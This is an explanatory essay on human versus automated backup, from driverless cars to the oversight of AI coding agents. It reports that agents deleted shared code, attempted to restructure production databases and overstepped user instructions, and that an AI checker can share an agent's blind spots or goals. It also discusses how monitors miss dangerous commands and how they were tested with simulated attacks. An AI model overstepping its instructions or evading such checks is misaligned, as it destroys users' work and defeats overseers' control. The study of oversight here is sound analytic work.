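Later work has mostly confirmed the average result. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022–23, a hint that the problem might be fading. But the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), then analyzed 420 newer papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Their paper, *AutoAnalysis*, again found that people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Results tended to be better when people and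 AI did different parts of the task.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants whether their answers were right. Combinations tended to do better in those studies, with an estimated g of 0.12 compared with −0.17 in the rest. Both intervals include zero, and the studies differed in other ways, so the result only justifies running a proper experiment. Drivers would also find it hard to learn this way, because someone who grabs the wheel from a driverless car usually never finds out what the car would have done.

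Few tasks in these experiments resemble driving, and in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The experiments therefore provide evidence against keeping a person as the backup for software that drives better, but little evidence about software that overrules a person.

### Waymo and the school buses

The strongest reason for keeping people at the wheel is that every car in a fleet can have the same flaw. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do, and by mid-September most of the fleet was using it. After stopping for a school bus, some cars calculated that they might be blocking it and drove past while its red lights were still flashing.

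Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all 3,067 of its cars had a software defect that could make them pass school buses illegally. Police issued 12 citations for it, and no car hit anyone. Waymo finished correcting the software on all the cars on November 17, less than two months after the first known incident. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

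The incidents continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations in all and Atlanta's schools six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

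Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, often for worse reasons. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per bus encountered for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those rates.

Even if human drivers and software made mistakes at the same rate, the risks would differ. If 1,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of making a mistake on a given day, independently of one another, they will make about 10 mistakes a day and almost never more than 25. If 1,000 cars run one program that has a 1% chance each day of making all of them err, the average is still 10 mistakes a day, but they all happen on about one day in 100, when all 1,000 cars err together.

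Shared software also makes past safety records a less reliable guide to future safety. Waymo's 271 million miles include the effects of flaws that have already appeared, but an update can change how every car drives within weeks, and Waymo's confidence intervals don't account for such changes. But a company can correct a whole fleet just as quickly, while no one can correct 1,000 careless drivers at once. Releasing new software to a small part of the fleet first would limit the damage from a faulty update without requiring people to drive again.

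### Other reasons to keep people driving

People can improvise in situations that engineers never anticipated, such as a flooded street or a police officer's unusual hand signals. This matters most in places where driverless cars have no safety record. Elsewhere, the crash figures already include the unusual situations the cars encountered, and the cars still did better than human drivers.

Another argument for keeping a human driver is that when a driver passes a stopped school bus, it is clear whom to punish. But the 12 citations show that the law can also hold a company to account, and a company can do more than any driver to prevent the next violation.

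People may also want to decide what a car should do. A passenger in a driverless taxi still chooses the destination, but driving also involves smaller choices, such as whether to risk blocking a bus or risk passing it. Waymo's engineers made that choice for everybody. Regulators could set some of these priorities publicly, which would give people a say without requiring them to drive.

People who rarely drive may lose the skill. This would matter if driverless cars took over the easy roads and left people to drive only in snow or on unmapped tracks, with less practice than they have now. That is a good reason to keep good machine backups in the cars people still drive, but a weak reason to have people drive in central Phoenix, where software has the better record.

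### The cost of waiting

The harm from keeping people at the wheel is easy to overlook because it is familiar. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, said in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year and have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, or roughly 30,000 fatal crashes annually. If driverless cars could take over a tenth of those miles and halve the fatal crash rate on them, each year of delay would mean about 1,500 more fatal crashes. Nobody has shown that driverless cars halve deaths, but Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes makes that assumption look conservative for city streets.

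A machine backup also doesn't help people who can't drive at all. In 2019, Toyota said one purpose of Chauffeur was to serve such people, citing age and infirmity as reasons someone might need it. A blind person without a driverless car will still need someone else to drive, however good Guardian becomes.

These arguments support driverless cars only where their record is good. Being safer than the average driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who drive drunk or fall asleep, and regulators could reasonably ask companies for more as the software improves.

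### Software that checks software

A second automated system could back up the software in a driverless car, a role Toyota proposed for Guardian in December 2019. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash suggests this can work, since ordinary emergency braking would probably have saved the pedestrian hit by Uber's self-driving car.

The backup is worth having only if it prevents more crashes than it causes, or

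p_m·(1 − q) > (1 − p_m)·f·c

The left side shrinks as the driverless software improves, while the right side stays about the same. Suppose a backup's false interventions cause 0.1 crashes per million occasions. If the primary makes 300 errors per million and the backup catches half of them, it prevents 150 crashes, far more than it causes. If the primary makes only 0.2 errors per million, the backup prevents 0.1 crashes, as many as it causes. Better primaries therefore need backups that make fewer false interventions. Programs written to the same specification also tend to fail on the same cases, which would raise q.

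Guardian would probably not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses. No collision was imminent, and Waymo's own collision avoidance was working throughout. A backup catches only the kinds of error its designers had in mind, so to catch this one it would need a traffic rule, written separately from the driving software, that the car must not move while a bus has its stop arm out.

### Asking a person for help

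Waymo's cars can also request help from a remote assistant, a person who gives the car information or advice but doesn't watch it continuously. This avoids the worst weakness of the human-backup design, because nobody has to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. But the software has to detect when it needs help, so the assistant can't catch a mistake the software makes with high confidence.

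An assistant can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that, on January 12, 2026, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. The car then sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

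The software had acted correctly until a person intervened, so this was a false intervention. The incident also shows that the flaw behind Waymo's recall can't be the only cause of the later violations. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. That would delay some cars unnecessarily, but a car that has already stopped can usually wait a few more seconds.

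### When the backup is really the primary

A third possibility is to keep people driving and make the backup software much stronger. To prevent 68% of crashes, it would have to deal with speeding, red lights and misjudged turns as well as rear-end crashes. Most of these require the software to act early, as in the MIT simulation, where it held an aggressive driver at an intersection until there was a gap in traffic. Each intervention like this makes the car safer but takes a decision away from the driver.

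At some point the driver is only making suggestions. You can't tell from the system's name when that has happened, but two measurements would help. One is how often the car does something different from what the driver commanded. Software is clearly a backup if it changes the command for a few seconds a month, but not if it does so for half of every trip. The other is what happens if the driver does nothing for several minutes. A car with AEB soon leaves the road or stops for an obstacle, because AEB can't steer it along its route. If the car would continue safely to the next town, its software can already do all the driving.

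Software could pass that second test and still be a backup if it normally left the driving to the person. But once the software can drive and usually does, the driver has little reason to pay attention and will probably become as inattentive as people who supervise partial automation. Regulators should then test the car as they would a driverless one, assuming the person contributes nothing. They also shouldn't blame the driver for a crash that the software would not have let the driver prevent.

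## What does this suggest for human oversight of AI?

The lesson from driving applies well when software can recognize a dangerous action and block it safely. For example, if an AI agent is about to delete a company's database, an automatic check is probably a better backup than a person who has to approve every command. Judgments such as business strategy have no equivalent of an imminent collision or of braking, so the lesson applies poorly to them.

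In office work under the machine-backup design, a person writes a report or a program and AI checks it for mistakes, as a spelling checker does. In the human-backup design, an AI agent (software that carries out a multi-step task by itself) does the work, and a person approves its actions or reviews the result. The best data come from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the programmer for permission first by default.

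### Writers who have made the comparison

In *Humans are not perfectly vigilant* (Pluralistic, 2024), the writer Cory Doctorow praises his car for warning him when he signals while another vehicle is in his blind spot. He calls a person helped this way a centaur, and a person who has to catch a machine's mistakes a reverse centaur. In his view, AI that writes code turns programmers into reverse centaurs, because its errors look just like good code. He expects businesses to choose reverse centaurs anyway because this lets them cut staff, whereas giving every radiologist a second opinion from AI adds to costs.

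In *You've got it*, the blogger henryaj prefers systems that are normally off and step in to prevent accidents, such as the F-16's ground-collision system and automatic braking, to cars that need a driver to take over at short notice. He considers the normally-off systems strictly easier to engineer. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* says that when autopilots were new, some specialists asked whether computers should monitor pilots instead of the reverse. It advises designers of AI systems to ask the same question.

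Autor and Manyika (2025) argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* that a tool meant to automate a whole job that fails to do so also makes a poor collaborator. They contrast automatic landing with the head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies. Airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tires when pilots land with the display. That comparison may have the same flaw as Tesla's if pilots leave the harder landings to the automation.

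People do supervise reliable machines badly. The claim that backup software is easier to build is true of automatic emergency braking (AEB), which only has to predict a collision. It was less true of Toyota's Guardian, which needed much of the technology of a driverless car. It may not be true of office work at all, because software that can find the flaw in any business plan needs nearly as much knowledge as software that can write one.

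### How well people check an agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. These users may not be careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Testing how carefully users review commands would require planting a dangerous one and seeing who notices.

Anthropic did that with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that researchers were evaluating them but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether each action may go ahead. The totals imply these results:

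| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to just under 90%. They caught 15% of the commands auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and auto mode tended to fail on the same commands. A tester who knew auto mode had found nothing might have done even worse.

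Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and a programmer with a live database open might read more carefully. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real programmers could catch four times as many and still miss almost half.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

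Many users had already given up on approving commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Users who bypassed the checks removed themselves as the backup, much as drivers turn off lane warnings that sound too often.

These figures cover only commands, and checking the code that agents write is probably harder. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review of research on oversight, reports that even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

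### What AI catches when people do the work

The largest study of software backing up people comes from medicine. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. Software called AI Consult reads the officers' notes during the visit and alerts them to possible errors, but the officers make every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), by Penda Health and OpenAI, covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and evaluates AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model. Independent doctors who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool, she would have sent an infant home. She heard a sign of a heart defect through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed it.

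A later randomized trial was less encouraging. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult over nearly 10,000 visits. ReachMD reports that documentation and treatment planning improved, but treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it.

The tool may still help patients, because the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. With about 5,000 visits in each group, chance alone could shift the difference in treatment failure rates by more than half a percentage point. If the tool had prevented 16% of failures, the rate would have fallen by only 0.3 points. Many errors also do no harm, because patients often recover whatever the treatment. So AI can find real mistakes in the work of trained people, but nobody has shown that this made Penda's patients healthier.

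### Four conditions for a good automatic backup

Much of AEB's success comes from four features. It can detect a hazard without information about what the driver is thinking. Its response, braking, is brief and usually safe. It has its own sensors, so it doesn't depend on the driver's eyes. And its authority is narrow: it can stop the car but can't set the route.

The table shows how these conditions apply to a coding agent about to delete a production database (the live one a business runs on) and to an agent that gives subtly wrong strategic advice.

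| Condition | Deleting the database | Wrong strategic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognizable without the primary's reasoning | Mostly, from the command and its target | No, a checker has to redo the analysis |
| Brief and usually safe response | Yes, refuse the command | No, withholding advice also has a cost |
| Separate sensing | Yes, the checker can query the database itself | Partly, if someone collects new data |
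| Narrow authority | Yes, it can only refuse | Only if it raises objections and doesn't decide |

### An agent about to delete a database

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clear out old test data. The agent has connected to the live database by mistake, and it prepares a command that would delete every customer's orders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of similar incidents, in which agents deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction and attempted to restructure a production database.

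Auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading a file, and sends riskier ones to a checking model. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't affect its decision. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecks the blocked actions, which reduces false blocks to 0.4%.

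Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the checker would wrongly block about 40 safe actions. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the checker missed 17%. At that rate, it would catch about eight of the 10 dangerous actions, and about five of every six blocks would be false. Drivers would never accept that from automatic emergency braking. But a false block, like a false alert in mammography, does little harm, because an agent that can't run a command usually finds another way to do the task.

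Refusing a command can be unsafe, however, just as it can be unsafe for AEB to stop a car on a railroad crossing. If a checker halts an agent halfway through moving records from one table to another, some records may be in neither table. The checker should therefore assess the whole operation before the agent starts it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Whether a command is hazardous therefore depends partly on what the user wanted, which the command doesn't show. The company could avoid the question by giving the agent a login that can read the live database but can't delete from it. A programmer who wants to delete something would then have to do it personally.

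Chemical plants use this kind of limit. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* explains that their emergency systems work independently of the software that optimizes production and shut equipment down when the pressure or temperature gets too high.

Mistakes in computer systems can also be reversible, unlike car crashes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests that agents should provide a way to undo their actions, so that people don't have to catch every mistake beforehand. If the company copies its database every hour and the agent can't change or delete the copies, the company can lose at most an hour of orders to a mistake by the agent.

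### An agent that gives subtly wrong advice

Now suppose a company asks an agent whether to start selling in another country. The agent writes a 40-page report that recommends doing so. The figures are accurate, but the agent has assumed that local competitors won't cut their prices, and they probably will.

No single sentence in the report is the equivalent of a stopped van. Software can check the arithmetic and confirm that the cited sources exist, but passing those checks could make the bad assumption look more reliable than it is. To find the flaw, a checker has to predict how competitors will behave, and if it uses the same market data as the agent, it may reach the same conclusion. Blocking the report doesn't help either, because the company still has to decide whether to enter the market, and staying out of a good one would also be a mistake.

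People aren't reliable judges of such advice. Autor and Manyika describe a 2024 study in which radiologists had access to software that performed better than two-thirds of them, yet their accuracy didn't improve on average. They often overruled the software when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain.

The managers could write down their own recommendation and reasons before they read the agent's, then ask AI to criticize both. This follows advice some radiologists give trainees, but nobody seems to have tested it on business strategy. They could also try one city first, so that a mistake would cost less. Neither method works like a brake, and the managers may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

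Subtle bugs in code fall between the two examples. Automated tests can catch some of them, because a test runs the program and compares the result with the right answer, regardless of the agent's reasoning. But tests miss mistakes that their author didn't think of, and the agent that wrote the code may also have written the tests.

### When human-first work is worth the cost

When a person writes and AI checks the work, the person stays in practice and has to think about every part of it. This arrangement suits tasks that people still do better than AI. On those tasks, people and AI together also tend to do better than either one alone. The main objection is that the arrangement is too slow to compete.

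In an invented example, a programmer needs eight hours to write some code that AI then checks, but only one hour to review the code if AI writes it. At $100 an hour, having the programmer write the code costs $700 more. If this prevents a serious error in one of every 100 such tasks, it saves money only if a serious error costs more than $70,000. An error might cost that much in software that sets radiation doses, but not in most web pages.

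Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are finished sets of code changes. But those customers chose auto mode, so they may differ from other customers, and a count of changes doesn't measure their value. The agent also writes the code whether or not a person approves its commands, so the figure doesn't compare AI-first work with human-first work. The difference in output between those two is probably much larger than 25%, and Doctorow is right that it will push companies toward AI-first work.

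A company that has people do the work first, with software as backup, may lose customers to cheaper rivals if buyers can't tell that its work has fewer errors. Regulators could require this slower method for the most dangerous work, as they require AEB in cars, but requiring it everywhere would waste effort. *The red flag for AI?* compares universal review to making a man with a flag walk ahead of every car, and argues that people should review decisions before they take effect only in a small class of cases that seriously affect an individual.

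### Fewer and better decisions for people

When AI does the work, people could make fewer decisions and prepare for them better. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error. But users know what they want, so they are well placed to judge a plan, while many can't easily tell what an obscure command will do.

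A person who reviews fewer commands can also catch more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of a reviewer who gets tired, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. Suppose a programmer reviews 100 requests and catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first half and 5% in the second, or 11% overall. If a filter sent the programmer only 10 requests, containing 90% of the dangerous ones, the programmer would catch 17% of those, or 15% of the total. That is still poor, so the automatic limits would have to stop most of the dangerous commands.

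*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses automatic parking to describe a better role for the human driver. The driver pauses the car when a group of small children approaches and lets the car continue after they pass, but doesn't check each turn of the wheel. Herrmann argues that if people have to intervene routinely, the company should fix or replace the AI.

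Handing a problem to an unprepared person can undo these gains. Auto mode goes back to asking the programmer after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the programmer takes over when the work is already going badly. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched off when the airspeed sensors iced up, and the startled pilots stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. A programmer has far more time than those pilots did, and a short account of what the agent was trying to do and why the checker blocked it would help them use that time better.

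### Checkers that share the agent's mistakes

An AI checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Henryaj worries about this in auto mode, where one Claude model judges another. He points out that terrain-following radar is a different kind of system from a pilot, while two Claude models apply much the same standards for good work.

Anthropic's results give this objection some support. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, but researchers had chosen those commands, so they didn't come from an agent's own misjudgment. Auto mode missed 17% of the real cases. In most of those misses, the checker treated vague instructions as consent, the same mistake that had often led the agents to overstep. With only 52 real cases, though, the true miss rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so the difference may be due to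 chance.

A more serious possibility is that an agent pursues a goal its users don't share, and that a checker with similar training shares that goal. When Anthropic described auto mode, it said it didn't currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. A checker from another company might help, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so its errors wouldn't be fully independent. Simple limits, such as a login that can't delete the database, should come first because they have no goals to share with the agent. AI checkers can then cover the cases that nobody can write a rule for.

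### Testing the people who check

A company that relies on human approval should find out how often its reviewers catch mistakes, most directly by planting errors. Airlines already use simulated faults to train pilots to diagnose problems. Planted errors may also make reviewers more attentive, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since a reviewer who catches an obviously destructive command may still miss a subtle bug. And they must be harmless if missed, which is why Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw.

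Companies should test AI checkers in the same way. In a two-week project, the AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with simulated attacks, and Anthropic used the results to improve the checker. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic never had access to. Planted errors work less well for strategic advice, because experts may disagree about whether a recommendation is wrong. A company could still plant a false assumption in a report and count how many managers question it.
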